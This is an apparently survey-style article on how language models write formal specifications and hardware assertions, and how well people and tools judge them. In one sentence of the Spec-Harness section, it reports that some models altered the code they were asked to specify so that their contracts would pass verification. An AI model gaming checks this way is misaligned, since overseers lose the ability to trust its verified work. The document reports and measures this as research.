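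The benefit again depended on who wrote the description. When the agent wrote its own EARS requirements, 57.2% of the issues passed the audit, about the same as with no requirements. This setting is closer to Kiro's, except that Kiro can ask the user what a requirement means.

### Larger changes and changes that can't be specified

The advantage of a supplied formal specification disappeared on SWE-bench Pro, whose patches are about ten times as long. The unaided agent passed the tests for 61.2% of 242 issues. It passed for 55.8% to 59.9% with a supplied formal specification, depending on the verifier, and for about 50% with a specification it wrote itself. Supplied EARS requirements raised the score to 73.1%. The audit lowered the scores much more here, to 17.4% for the unaided agent and 31.4% with the EARS requirements.

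Ma and colleagues suggest that the formal specifications drew the agent's attention to only part of the work. The specifications describe slightly more than one function per issue on average, while the patches add or change about nine. EARS requirements can cover more because writers can add an English sentence without modeling the surrounding code.

Ma and colleagues could also write EARS requirements for the 22 SWE-bench Pro issues that no precondition or postcondition can describe. Many of these issues are renamings, such as adding the prefix "cmd-" to six commands in a web browser, which an ordinary test can check. Six of the 22 instead change how other code calls a function, how a program stores its data internally, or effects such as how it starts another process.

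## Timing assertions in chip design

Preconditions and postconditions describe a single function call, but a chip runs continuously, and its circuits take in new inputs at every tick of a clock. Many of its requirements therefore concern order and delay, such as how soon a request must get an answer. Chip engineers were writing such requirements in a checkable form before language models could help them.

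Engineers check chip designs before manufacture because a bug in a finished chip is extraordinarily expensive to fix and may lead to a recall, whereas a company can usually correct software with an update, as Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AssertLLM2*. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, cite a 2024 industry study in which projects had, at their peak, an average of more than 14 engineers checking the design and about 12 creating it. The designers also spent about half of their time on checking.

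Hardware also suits exhaustive checking because a digital circuit has finitely many states. Its state is the contents of its storage bits, and *n* bits can hold 2ⁿ combinations.

### A request and a grant

Most chip assertions are written in SystemVerilog, a language for designing and checking circuits. This one requires a circuit to grant every request within one to three clock cycles:

```systemverilog
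assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  req |-> ##[1:3] gnt);
```

The first line makes the checker read the signals once per cycle, when the clock signal rises, and suspends the rule while the circuit resets. In the second line, `|->` means "if … then" and `##[1:3]` means "one to three cycles later". Whenever `req` is 1, `gnt` must be 1 in at least one of the next three cycles, and a grant in the same cycle doesn't count.

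Suppose a processor and a display share a memory. The circuit remembers a request from the processor and grants it in the first later cycle in which the display isn't using the memory. This sequence of signals, called a trace, breaks the rule:

| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `req` (processor asks) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `disp` (display uses the memory) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
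| `gnt` (processor gets the memory) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The request in cycle 1 needs a grant by cycle 4, but the display uses the memory until then. A simulation would miss the problem if none of its test inputs kept the display busy for three cycles in a row.

A model checker finds the trace by checking every state the circuit can reach. It has to distinguish only four situations here: no request is waiting, or the display has delayed a waiting request for zero, one or two cycles so far. Each situation allows four combinations of `req` and `disp`, so 16 steps cover everything the circuit can do. Four of those steps lead from reset to the violation, and the checker returns them as a counterexample. If the engineer then limits the display to two cycles in a row, no step leads to a violation, and the assertion holds for input sequences of any length.

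The engineer could also leave the circuit alone and tell the checker to assume that the display never sends requests in three consecutive cycles. The proof would then not apply to a chip whose display does. Real designs are also far larger. A circuit with 100 storage bits has more than 10³⁰ possible states. Model checkers can avoid visiting them one by one, but they sometimes run out of time without an answer.

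The assertion is incomplete because a circuit with `gnt` stuck at 1 satisfies it. Engineers would add a second assertion that forbids grants when no request is waiting.

### Assertions that pass emptily

Like the "if … then" formulas in Kiro's analysis, the assertion is true whenever its condition is false. If `req` never becomes 1, perhaps because somebody connected the wrong wire, the model checker will prove the assertion even for a circuit that never grants anything. Engineers call such a proof vacuous. To detect it, they ask the checker a second question, whether `req` can ever be 1:

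```systemverilog
cover property (@(posedge clk) req);
```

If the checker finds no trace in which this happens, the proof of the main assertion means nothing.

Empty passes are common among assertions that language models write. Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, tested two assertion-writing systems on two designs and found that between 22% and 33% of the assertions were vacuous. The paper gives 36% for the worst case, but its counts, 75 of 224, give 33%. Mali and Karfa attribute the vacuous assertions mainly to models inventing signal names. An undefined signal may never become 1, so a condition that depends on it may never be met.

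### Translating English into assertions

The standard test of how well models write assertions is FVEval, which Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built at the chip company NVIDIA and describe in *FVEval*. It has three tasks:

- **NL2SVA-Human** contains 79 assertions that experts wrote for common components such as queues and counters. The model gets an English description and the surrounding code.
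- **NL2SVA-Machine** contains 300 randomly generated assertions, which GPT-4o described in English and people checked.
- **Design2SVA** contains 192 generated circuits. The model gets a circuit without any description and has to propose an important assertion about it.

Two assertions can look different and mean the same thing, so for the first two tasks FVEval uses a formal tool to compare the model's assertion with the reference. The tool tries to prove that the reference allows every trace the model's assertion allows, and then the reverse. If both proofs succeed, the assertions are equivalent. If the model had written `##[1:2]` instead of `##[1:3]` in the memory rule, only one proof would succeed, because every grant within two cycles is also within three, but a grant in the third cycle satisfies only the original. FVEval counts this as partially correct. Comparing the assertions as text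 would be unreliable, since Kang and colleagues found almost no correlation between textual similarity and equivalence.

In 2024, GPT-4o wrote an assertion equivalent to the reference for 45.6% of the expert tasks, and one that was at least partially correct for 58.2%. The second figure is too high, as one of the paper's examples shows. GPT-4o had to assert that data pushed into a queue must eventually come out, and it wrote `wr_push |-> ##[1:$] rd_pop`, where `$` means that there is no upper limit. Without the keyword `strong`, such an assertion fails only if no possible future could satisfy it. The data could always come out in the next cycle, so GPT-4o's assertion can never fail. It still got partial credit because the reference implies it, but any assertion implies one that can never fail.

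Some of the English is also ambiguous. One description requires that a circuit is never "on hold or busy or on continued grant at the same time". The expert meant that at most one of the three signals may be 1. GPT-4o ruled out only the case where all three are 1, which is arguably a valid reading of the sentence.

Scores have risen considerably since then. *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results on both translation tasks. The table shows how often a model's first assertion was equivalent to the reference.

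| Model | Expert-written | Machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as tested by Kang and colleagues | 45.6% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o, as tested by Zou and colleagues | 64.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.6% | 81.0% |
| CodeV-SVA-14B, a specialised model | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Zou and colleagues' model | 78.8% | 87.0% |

The winning model has seven billion parameters. It learned from CodeV-SVA-14B, a model twice its size, and an equivalence checker was used to weight the smaller model's own attempts during training. Attempts equivalent to the reference counted most, those that only implied it or were only implied by it counted less, and the rest were not used.

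The two rows for GPT-4o differ by 18.5 and 25.5 points, so some of the apparent progress since 2024 must come from changes in the test procedure or the model version. The winner leads CodeV-SVA-14B by two or three assertions on the expert tasks, which could easily be chance. These tasks also test timing very little, since 62 of the 79 reference assertions contain no timing operator. Models tend to reuse a few familiar "if … then" patterns whatever the description requires. CodeV-SVA-14B used an implication or a limited delay in 46 of its 79 assertions, although only 6 of the references did. Some of the 46 may still be equivalent to their references, because the same rule can often be written with or without an implication.

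### Showing which phrase became which formula

A user who receives a wrong formula may not be able to tell which part of the sentence the model misread. *nl2spec*, by Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), describes an interface that makes this visible. It uses linear temporal logic, which underlies SystemVerilog assertions and several similar languages. This logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

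| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X a | *a* holds in the next step |
| F a | *a* holds now or at some later step |
| G a | *a* holds now and at every later step |
| a U b | *b* holds at some point, and *a* holds until then |

The memory rule becomes G(req → (X gnt ∨ X X gnt ∨ X X X gnt)), where ∨ means "or".

The user types a sentence, and a language model returns a formula and a list that matches phrases in the sentence to parts of the formula. The interface queries the model several times, displays the most frequent translation of each phrase and offers the others as alternatives. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the model wrote G(a ∧ b), which requires both *a* and *b* to hold all the time. The list showed that the model had mistranslated "b holds as well". Correcting that translation to "→ b" led the model to produce G(a → b), as intended.

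To test nl2spec, five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult for a model, along with the formulas they had in mind. Using OpenAI's Codex, nl2spec translated 16 (44.4%) correctly without help. Up to three rounds of corrections fixed another 15, for a total of 31 (86.1%). These 15 took an average of 1.86 rounds. The remaining five included "once a happened, b won't happen again".

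The experts in what the paper calls a user study only supplied the sentences. Cosler and colleagues appear to have made the corrections themselves, and they knew the intended formulas. The 86.1% shows that correcting single pieces can work, but it doesn't measure how often a user would notice a wrong piece. This matters because people often misread temporal logic. At least nine of the sentences were also ambiguous. For "whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the model's formula required *b* exactly two steps later, while the expert meant that *b* must hold immediately or one step later. Many readers would probably think *b* must hold in both of the next two steps.

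### Agents that write the design and the assertions

Assertions can also help a model write a better design. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (Tan, Meng and Lyu, 2026) describes a system in which a model turns an English description into assertions, translates these back into precise English, and adds them to the prompt. For a circuit that divides whole numbers, this adds a requirement missing from the original description, that the remainder must be smaller than the divisor. The model then writes the design, and a model checker tests it against the assertions. If the checker finds a counterexample, a model decides whether the design, the description or the assertion is at fault, and the system revises that one.

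The added requirements made the model's designs more consistent. For each of five difficult tasks, ten designs written from the original description behaved in four to nine different ways. With the added requirements, that fell to between one and three. After one round of corrections, all ten designs for each task behaved identically and passed the official tests.

Results on larger benchmarks were weaker. Averaged over five models, pass@1 rose from 17.0% to 38.0% on 38 tasks from an open-source processor and from 4.9% to 19.8% on nine tasks from a floating-point unit. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counterexamples helped more when the prompt already contained the added requirements. On the processor tasks, they raised the score from 12.2% to 18.1% with the original description and from 29.3% to 40.2% with the extended one. About one in ten of the assertions that the tool could run passed vacuously.

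The model fills gaps in the description without asking the user. The meaning of division implies that the remainder must be smaller than the divisor, but what a circuit should return after a division by zero is a design choice. Ten identical designs could all reflect the same wrong guess, just as the Python programs that Richter and Papadakis sampled often shared a misreading.

In *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs*, Müller, Liu and Drechsler (2026) put structured English between the request and the two formal texts, the design and the assertions. One agent writes scenarios in a "given, when, then" pattern, similar in purpose to EARS. For an arithmetic circuit, a scenario might be "given operands A and B and the code for addition, when the clock rises, then the result should be A + B." The scenarios must use symbols such as A and B instead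 of sample numbers, so that each can become an assertion about all inputs. A second agent writes the design from the scenarios, and a third writes the assertions.

With Claude Sonnet 5, the designs passed the tests for 139 of the 156 mostly small circuits in VerilogEval v2, but for only 14 of the 45 in ChipBench, a newer benchmark with more complex designs. The team tested the assertions on 23 designs from AssertLLM2. A formal tool proved 43.1% of the agents' assertions on the correct design, compared with 67.8% of those Claude Sonnet 5 wrote from a plain prompt. But formal coverage, which estimates how much of the design a set of assertions checks, was 39.5% for the agents' assertions and 15.5% for those from the plain prompt. The plain prompt therefore seems to have produced many assertions that were easy to prove and checked little.

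Müller and colleagues scored the designs and the assertions separately, against the benchmarks' references. They report no results for the complete workflow, in which the third agent's assertions check the second agent's design. Both agents work from the same scenarios, so one misreading can end up in both the design and the assertions, as with Kiro.

### Assertions that approve a bug

The danger is greater when a model writes the assertions after reading the design, because it may describe what the circuit does instead of what it should do. Mali and Karfa demonstrate this with a circuit that adds two four-bit numbers. At each position, the circuit adds two digits and the carry from the position before, and it should carry a 1 whenever at least two of the three are 1. A planted mistake makes it carry a 1 only when both digits are 1, so it loses the carry at the second position when adding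 3 + 1 and gives 0.

A model wrote 14 assertions from this faulty design, and a formal tool could prove only five of them on a correct adder. An assertion that the carry is 1 exactly when both digits are 1 would pass on the faulty adder and fail on the correct one, so an engineer who trusted it would wrongly conclude that the faulty adder works.

FVEval's Design2SVA task cannot detect this problem, because it counts an assertion as correct if the tool can prove it on the design that the model has just read. A model would score just as high if that design were wrong. In one example, GPT-4o read a circuit that moves from state 2 to state 0, 1 or 3, and got full credit for asserting exactly that. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) reports 82.0% on this task for ProofLoop, an agent that consults a formal tool as it works. In 2024, GPT-4o's first attempts scored 10.4% on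 one type of circuit and 37.3% on the other, so this is a large improvement at describing circuits accurately.

Assertions written by a system that reads the design may share the design's errors, so *ChatSVA* (2026) writes them from the specification document alone and leaves such systems out of its comparisons. But a model that hasn't seen the design may get its signal names wrong. When Mali and Karfa had a model write 20 assertions from the adder's specification, four referred to a signal that the design didn't contain. They recommend giving the model the design's signal names, but never deriving requirements from the design's behaviour.

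### Planted faults and coverage

A proof on a correct design shows that an assertion isn't too strict, but not that it would catch a fault. Researchers therefore plant faults in the design and count how many the assertions detect. *AssertCoder* (2025) removes every assertion that detects none of the planted faults, then asks the model for new assertions aimed at the faults that every assertion missed. On a controller for I²C, a simple connection between chips, the assertions in *AssertGen* (2025) caught 31.14% of the faults, while those from two earlier systems caught less than 2%. The result depends on which faults the researchers plant, and an assertion that detects none of them may still detect others.

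AssertLLM2, by Wu and colleagues, tests models on 83 real designs with at least 200 lines of code each. In one setting, the model receives only the specification. In the other, it also receives a version of the design with five planted faults, which its assertions have to expose. The second setting directly tests whether the model's assertions follow the specification or reproduce the design's faults. AssertLLM2 uses the correct design only for scoring.

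Coverage measures how much of the design a set of assertions involves, but some versions are easy to satisfy. The loosest version counts every part of the design that could influence a signal in an assertion. By this measure, the plain-prompt assertions in Müller and colleagues' experiment covered 99.9% of the designs, although their formal coverage was only 15.5%. In the tests where Mali and Karfa found so many empty passes, formal coverage was between 70% and 86%, but they argue that the empty passes inflated it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that proofs, coverage and planted faults all fail to establish that an assertion matches the specification.

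*Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these remedies to find bugs that existing tests miss. It uses four components of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. All four come with mature tests, but the tests for the pulse generator, for example, discard any pulse of unexpected length, so they cannot detect a bug that changes the length.

A language model receives the specification and a compressed record of every signal during a passing test run, but not the design. It must list behaviour that doesn't match the specification. The prompt doesn't ask whether the behaviour is legal, because that would encourage the model to find an interpretation that permits it. A second model turns the list into assertions. It receives an excerpt of the design, from which it may take signal names and the conditions under which a rule applies, but it must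 take the required behaviour from the specification.

The team inserted 564 bugs and kept the 68 that changed the circuit's behaviour during the tests without making any test fail. The first model noticed the effects of 55. For 41 of them, the system produced an assertion that failed on the faulty design and that a formal tool could prove non-vacuously on the original. On the original designs, the first model reported only places where OpenTitan's documentation contradicts the design.

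The 41 confirmations required a correct version of each design, which an engineer looking for unknown bugs doesn't have. Without one, the engineer has to read the specification when an assertion fails and decide whether the design or the assertion is wrong. This is still much less work than writing all the assertions by hand, and the counterexample shows which behaviour to judge.

### Timing in types

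A compiler can rule out some timing errors before anyone writes an assertion. *Modular Hardware Design with Timeline Types* (2023) presents Filament, a hardware language in which a component's type specifies when its inputs and outputs are valid. Suppose a multiplier takes two numbers in one cycle, delivers the product two cycles later and can start a new multiplication only every three cycles. The compiler rejects a design that reads the product after one cycle, when the wire still carries a meaningless value, or that gives the multiplier new numbers before the three cycles have passed. Engineers can add such types to components written in other languages, but the compiler cannot check that those types are correct.

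This takes little extra work, since an engineer who uses the multiplier has to know its timing anyway. The guarantee covers every input, but these types, like ordinary ones, would accept a component that adds instead of multiplying. Filament is also limited to circuits with fixed timing, so it couldn't express the rule about the shared memory, where the delay depends on what the display is doing.

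## Whether programmers can tell a right specification from a wrong one

Nearly all of these methods rely on a person to read a formal statement, or an English version of it, and decide whether it matches what they want. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well programmers do this. Their 86 participants recognised 74% of correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of incorrect ones as incorrect.

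### The experiment with 86 programmers

The experiment used 26 short Python functions from HumanEval, each with an English description. Each function had one correct and one incorrect postcondition, which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. A postcondition counted as correct if it was sound, meaning that it never failed on a right result. Participants were told to assume that the code was right. For each of ten postconditions, they decided whether it described the function's behaviour, rated how completely it did so, and gave their confidence. Two thirds of the participants were professional developers, but neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy.

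The participants approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they caught incorrect assertions no more often than guessing would have. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that an assertion is right. If 80% of a model's assertions were right, an assertion that one of these programmers approved would have about an 85% chance of being right, and one that they rejected would still have a 68% chance.

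Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so a tool couldn't use it to identify answers that were likely to be wrong. Time was a slightly better indicator. People who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted one.

Kaufman and Murali had designed the experiment to study explanatory comments and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only during the analysis. The gap is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI writes, or that refuting a logical statement may take more effort than confirming it. The proportion of errors could also matter, since half of the assertions were wrong and someone used to mostly correct assertions might approve too many.

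### A wrong assertion worked by hand

The largest gap was for a function called `common`, which returns the sorted, distinct elements that two lists share. This was the incorrect postcondition, where `ret` is the function's result:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Suppose `l1` is [1,1,2] and `l2` is [1,4], so a correct program returns [1] as `ret`. The assertion keeps each number in `l1` that is also in `l2` and occurs once in `ret`. It therefore keeps both 1s and drops the 2, which gives [1,1]. This is not equal to [1], so the assertion fails on a correct program. The condition `ret.count(value) == 1` doesn't remove repeats, though it looks as if it does, because it counts them in `ret`, which has none.

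Only 10% of the participants who saw this incorrect assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. The function's description includes two examples, and the incorrect assertion passes both because neither has a repeated number in the first list. For a function that matches parentheses, by contrast, 82% of participants rejected the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one. Each assertion got only about 14 usable answers on average, so the figures for single functions are rough.

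The correct postcondition for `common` has a fault of its own:

```python
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))
```

The correct assertion requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted without repeats. An empty list meets these conditions whatever the inputs are. The incorrect assertion also accepts an empty list, since `ret.count(value)` is then 0 for every number and the right-hand side is empty. A programmer who judged both assertions correctly would therefore still have approved one that a program can pass by always returning an empty list.

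Participants did rate completeness separately, and Kaufman and Murali compared their ratings of correct assertions with the share of buggy programs each assertion could detect. The correlation was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched. They conclude that developers have "an intuitive understanding of completeness", which seems too strong a claim for such a weak correlation.

### Explanations in English

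Some assertions had no comment. The others had a comment that matched the assertion exactly, added a condition, left one out, or added one and left out another. For example, one comment on the correct assertion about `common` included the conditions that the elements are in both lists and in order, but left out that they are distinct.

Even exact comments made no significant difference to accuracy, although Kaufman and Murali had predicted that comments would help. People spent about 20 seconds longer on an assertion that had an exact comment. Accuracy was lowest with comments that left out a condition, at 54% compared with 63% with no comment, while confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. Accuracy with these incomplete comments was significantly lower only when compared with exact comments, and only narrowly, with no correction for the number of comparisons. The lack of a benefit from comments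 is the more useful finding, though an experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit.

These comments appeared alongside the formal text. The experiment didn't test showing users English in place of the formula or code, as Kiro and verifiable literate programming do. A missing condition would be harder to notice then, because the reader would have nothing to compare the English with. This is a good reason to derive most of the English by fixed rules, as Yuan and colleagues do.

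### How programmers reached their answers

To find out why people missed errors, Kaufman and Murali had ten more programmers think aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer read the English first and then looked for confirmation in the code. Programmers often then matched each part of the assertion with a part of the description or code. Matching works well for finding omissions. For example, one participant immediately noticed that an incorrect assertion failed to require three inputs to be whole numbers. But matching works badly for `common`, because every part of the description seems to have a counterpart in the assertion.

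Trying an input on which the assertion might fail would have exposed the error. Programmers tried such an input in 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged an assertion to be wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected the assertion was wrong and used the example to confirm it. They seldom looked for a counterexample to an assertion that seemed fine. Relying on intuition was the riskiest habit. It played a part in 12 of the 50 answers, including 7 of the 11 wrong ones.

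The functions were short, and one assertion could summarise most of what each did, so larger programs would probably be harder. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, but that doesn't make people better at spotting the remaining ones, which may be subtler. The participants were also judging somebody else's request. A user who knows what they want might notice a mismatch more easily, or might read their own intention into the formula.

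### Reading temporal logic

Earlier studies of temporal logic found similar problems. In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people judged specifications for a simulated game of capture the flag. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical quantities and time limits to linear temporal logic. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met a specification would win the game for the blue team, some plan could meet it and still lose, or no plan could meet it.

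Average accuracy was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were biased towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. If a specification requires an agent only to reach the flag within 20 steps, people can easily imagine a plan that does so safely, but a plan that runs into an opponent on the way home also meets the specification.

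People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Replacing the symbols with English words and indenting the conditions did not significantly change accuracy, although participants preferred that version. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the papers' own authors.

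Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after a speaker at a research talk explained linear temporal logic wrongly and nobody in the audience objected. They tested two groups of students who had taken lectures on the logic and 29 researchers who had used it before. When describing a formula in English, the two groups of students were wrong 23% and 24% of the time, and the researchers 15%. When writing a formula from an English sentence, both groups of students were wrong 47% of the time, and the researchers 28%.

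Many errors came from a missing G, the operator for "now and at every later step". Without a G in front, the formula red → X X X red means only that if a red light is on at the first step, it will be on again three steps later, though it looks like a rule for every step. Another common error concerned U, "until". The formula red U green requires the green light to come on eventually, but about half of the students in one group described such formulas as if the second condition might never be met.

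Several students also wrote G(red) U ¬red for a light that stays on until it goes off. This formula is true whenever the red light is off at the start, because "until" is satisfied immediately if its second condition already holds, but the paper calls it unsatisfiable. So even specialists in these misconceptions can misread a formula with two temporal operators.

### Measuring a specification with tests

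Since people are poor at telling right specifications from wrong ones, a machine could do the job instead. Lahiri describes a way to score a specification using only tests, before anyone has written the program. The specification is sound, as far as the tests can show, if it holds for every known input-output pair. To measure completeness, a tool alters the outputs and calculates the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

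The Dafny specification for common elements, which accepted an empty list, shows how this works. In slightly simplified notation, where `r` is the result, its two postconditions are:

```dafny
ensures forall v :: v in r ==> v in a[..] && v in b[..]
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]
```

Take a test in which the arrays contain 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, and the result should be [2,3]. Both postconditions hold, so the specification passes as sound. Now suppose that a tool alters the output in four ways:

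| Altered output | With `==>` ("implies") | With `<==>` ("if and only if") |
|---|---|---|
| [2,4] | Rejected, 4 is not in the first array | Rejected |
| [2,2] | Rejected, 2 occurs twice | Rejected |
| [2] | Accepted | Rejected, 3 is missing |
| [] | Accepted | Rejected, 2 and 3 are missing |

The original specification scores 50% for completeness, and changing one symbol raises the score to 100%. The experts who called the original "strong" may have done so because both of its lines are true and together sound like a full description. Across the evaluation, the automated scores revealed three wrong labels of this sort and two specifications with copying errors, all of which people had missed.

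The scores depend on the choice of tests and alterations. The incorrect assertion about `common` would pass as sound on the two examples in the function's description, because only a test with a repeated number in the first list exposes it. An alteration can also produce another acceptable answer, such as [3,2] where order doesn't matter. A sound specification has to accept that answer, so it loses points. Some specifications contain statements about infinitely many values, which nobody can check by running them, so Lahiri and colleagues developed a way to evaluate these with a solver.

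### Spec-Harness

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to preconditions and applies it to contracts for Java methods. In one example, a method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a contract for it whose postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter, so a program that turned *a* into *Q* would pass. The precondition also excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. The verifier accepted this contract because the method meets it.

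Spec-Harness gives such a contract four scores. For the postcondition, it measures the share of correct outputs it accepts and the share of altered outputs it rejects. For the precondition, it measures the share of legitimate inputs it admits and the share of failure-causing inputs it excludes. A low score shows which clause needs changing and whether it is too strict or too loose. To calculate the scores, Spec-Harness replaces the method's body with a fixed input and output and has the verifier try to prove that the clause holds or that it doesn't. It leaves out cases where the verifier can prove neither.

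Misu and colleagues scored nearly 15,000 contracts that had passed the verifier, most of them from six language models and the rest from two older tools. No postcondition appeared in 22.7% of them, and in at most another 5.6% the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. Houdini, one of the older tools, got the most contracts past the verifier, with 94% on one benchmark. But in 91% of its verified contracts with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every legitimate input, so the proofs were vacuous.

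Coding agents can use the scores while they work. With them, Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote contracts that met both thresholds on held-out tests for 75% of tasks in one benchmark, up from 60%, and 41% in the other, up from 25%. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%, though the second gain could be due to chance. Claude Code also got fewer contracts past the verifier, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove and each agent had only ten tool calls per task.

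The scores only approximate human judgement. Two doctoral students assessed 100 of the contracts, and the combined score for the postcondition matched their verdict on 67. Most of the disagreements came from preconditions that excluded legitimate inputs. The combined score does not cover this error, but the separate precondition score can detect it.

### Where the right answers come from

Spec-Harness treats the outputs of a reference program as correct. If that program has a bug, a contract that accurately describes the buggy behavior will get the top score. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures a specification's strength by counting how many altered versions of a program it rejects, but also starts from an existing program. The SWE-Proof audit similarly took the maintainers' patch as its standard.

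For a new program, somebody has to supply the expected outputs. If the request is to remove duplicates, a test that expects [1,2,3,4] from [1,2,3,2,4] will fail a contract that removes every copy of a repeated value, and a test that expects [1,3,4] will fail a contract that keeps one copy. The measure can show whether a contract matches the tests, but not which test is right. A person can, however, confirm a few expected outputs instead of judging the general rule directly, and let the machine compare the two.

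### Judging an example or judging a rule

This may explain why TiCoder, which asked its users about single results rather than general rules, roughly doubled their accuracy at judging programs. For example, the incorrect assertion about `common` accepts only an empty list as the result for [1,1,2] and [1,4]. Few programmers would say yes if a tool asked whether the function should return an empty list here, yet nine in ten approved the assertion.

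The closest evidence comes from *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues. Participants decided whether a particular trace satisfied a formula, described other formulas in English, and wrote formulas of their own. The table shows how often they were wrong.

| Group | Matching a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
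|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Britain, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students in Britain, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers, mostly from a symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Students in the US, before a lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same US course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Matching a trace was the easiest task for every group. Part of the difference comes from guessing, which is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never when writing a formula. Participants also compared each trace with a formula on the page, whereas a TiCoder user compares a result with their own intention and doesn't need to understand any formula.

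Other evidence suggests that it also helps to have alternatives to choose from. In Barnaby and colleagues' test of Socrates, students got most multiple-choice questions about whole classes of inputs right, but did worse when they had to supply an output. So people can do well with general rules when the rules are in plain English and the alternatives are side by side. Similarly, because people tend to approve a specification when it is the only one shown, Siu and colleagues suggest asking users which of several is valid and showing examples of the behaviour that each allows.

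A system could also avoid showing users the formula at all. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that finds a temporal formula by asking the user to accept or reject example traces. Suppose a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery follow every pickup at some point. The trace "pickup, pickup, delivery" satisfies this formula but violates a stricter candidate, so the program shows it to the user. The user rejects the trace, which eliminates the looser formula. In this example, the program needed 16 labelled traces and one hint in English to find the right formula.

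Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 formulas, and it identified all of them when it compared every remaining candidate. But the labels came from a simulated user who never made a mistake. One wrong label eliminates the right formula, as in TiCoder. A person who mislabelled 5% of traces at random would have a 44% chance of labelling 16 traces correctly.

None of these studies compares examples with rules directly. TiCoder's participants saw few plausible wrong outputs, so they may have had few chances to approve one by mistake. Kaufman and Murali cite TiCoder but don't test it. A direct comparison could reuse their 26 functions. Some programmers would judge the incorrect assertions as before, and others would judge a specific input and a result that the assertion wrongly accepts or rejects.

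## Safety specifications about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal specifications to effects in the physical world, such as a requirement that a gas tank must not burst. A postcondition or timing assertion can't express this requirement, because it restricts only what a program returns or the signals in a circuit, and whether the tank bursts also depends on the tank itself. Under the proposal, people would set limits on what may happen in the world, and an AI system could act only with a checkable argument that it will stay within them.

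The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable and often sets a maximum probability for unacceptable ones. A verifier then checks the system against the specification, using the world model to work out the consequences of its actions. The system can be built in any way, and even a neural network that nobody understands could pass if the verifier can show that its outputs are safe according to the world model.

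### A tank with a pressure limit

Suppose an AI system has to write the control program for a tank that may burst above 10 bar. The engineers' world model works in whole bars and one-minute steps:

- The tank starts at 7 bar. Filling it for a minute adds 1 bar, and venting it for a minute removes 1 bar.
- In any minute, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a surge in the supply pipe adds another 2 bar, independently of what happens in other minutes.

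Under the safety specification, the probability that the pressure exceeds 10 bar at any time in an hour must be at most 1 in 10,000.

The AI first proposes filling the tank whenever it is at 8 bar or below and venting it otherwise. The verifier rejects this because filling at 8 bar during a surge raises the pressure to 11 bar. The tank would spend about half its time at 8 bar, so the chance of exceeding the limit within an hour is about 3%.

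The AI then lowers the threshold so the tank fills at 7 bar or below and vents at 8 or above. A surge during filling now raises the pressure to 10 bar at most. The pressure can exceed 10 only if a surge arrives when it is already at 10, and it is at 10 only in the minute after an earlier surge. Exceeding the limit therefore takes surges in two consecutive minutes. An hour contains 59 pairs of consecutive minutes, and each pair has a one in a million chance of two surges. The total risk is at most 59 in a million, or about 0.006%, which meets the specification.

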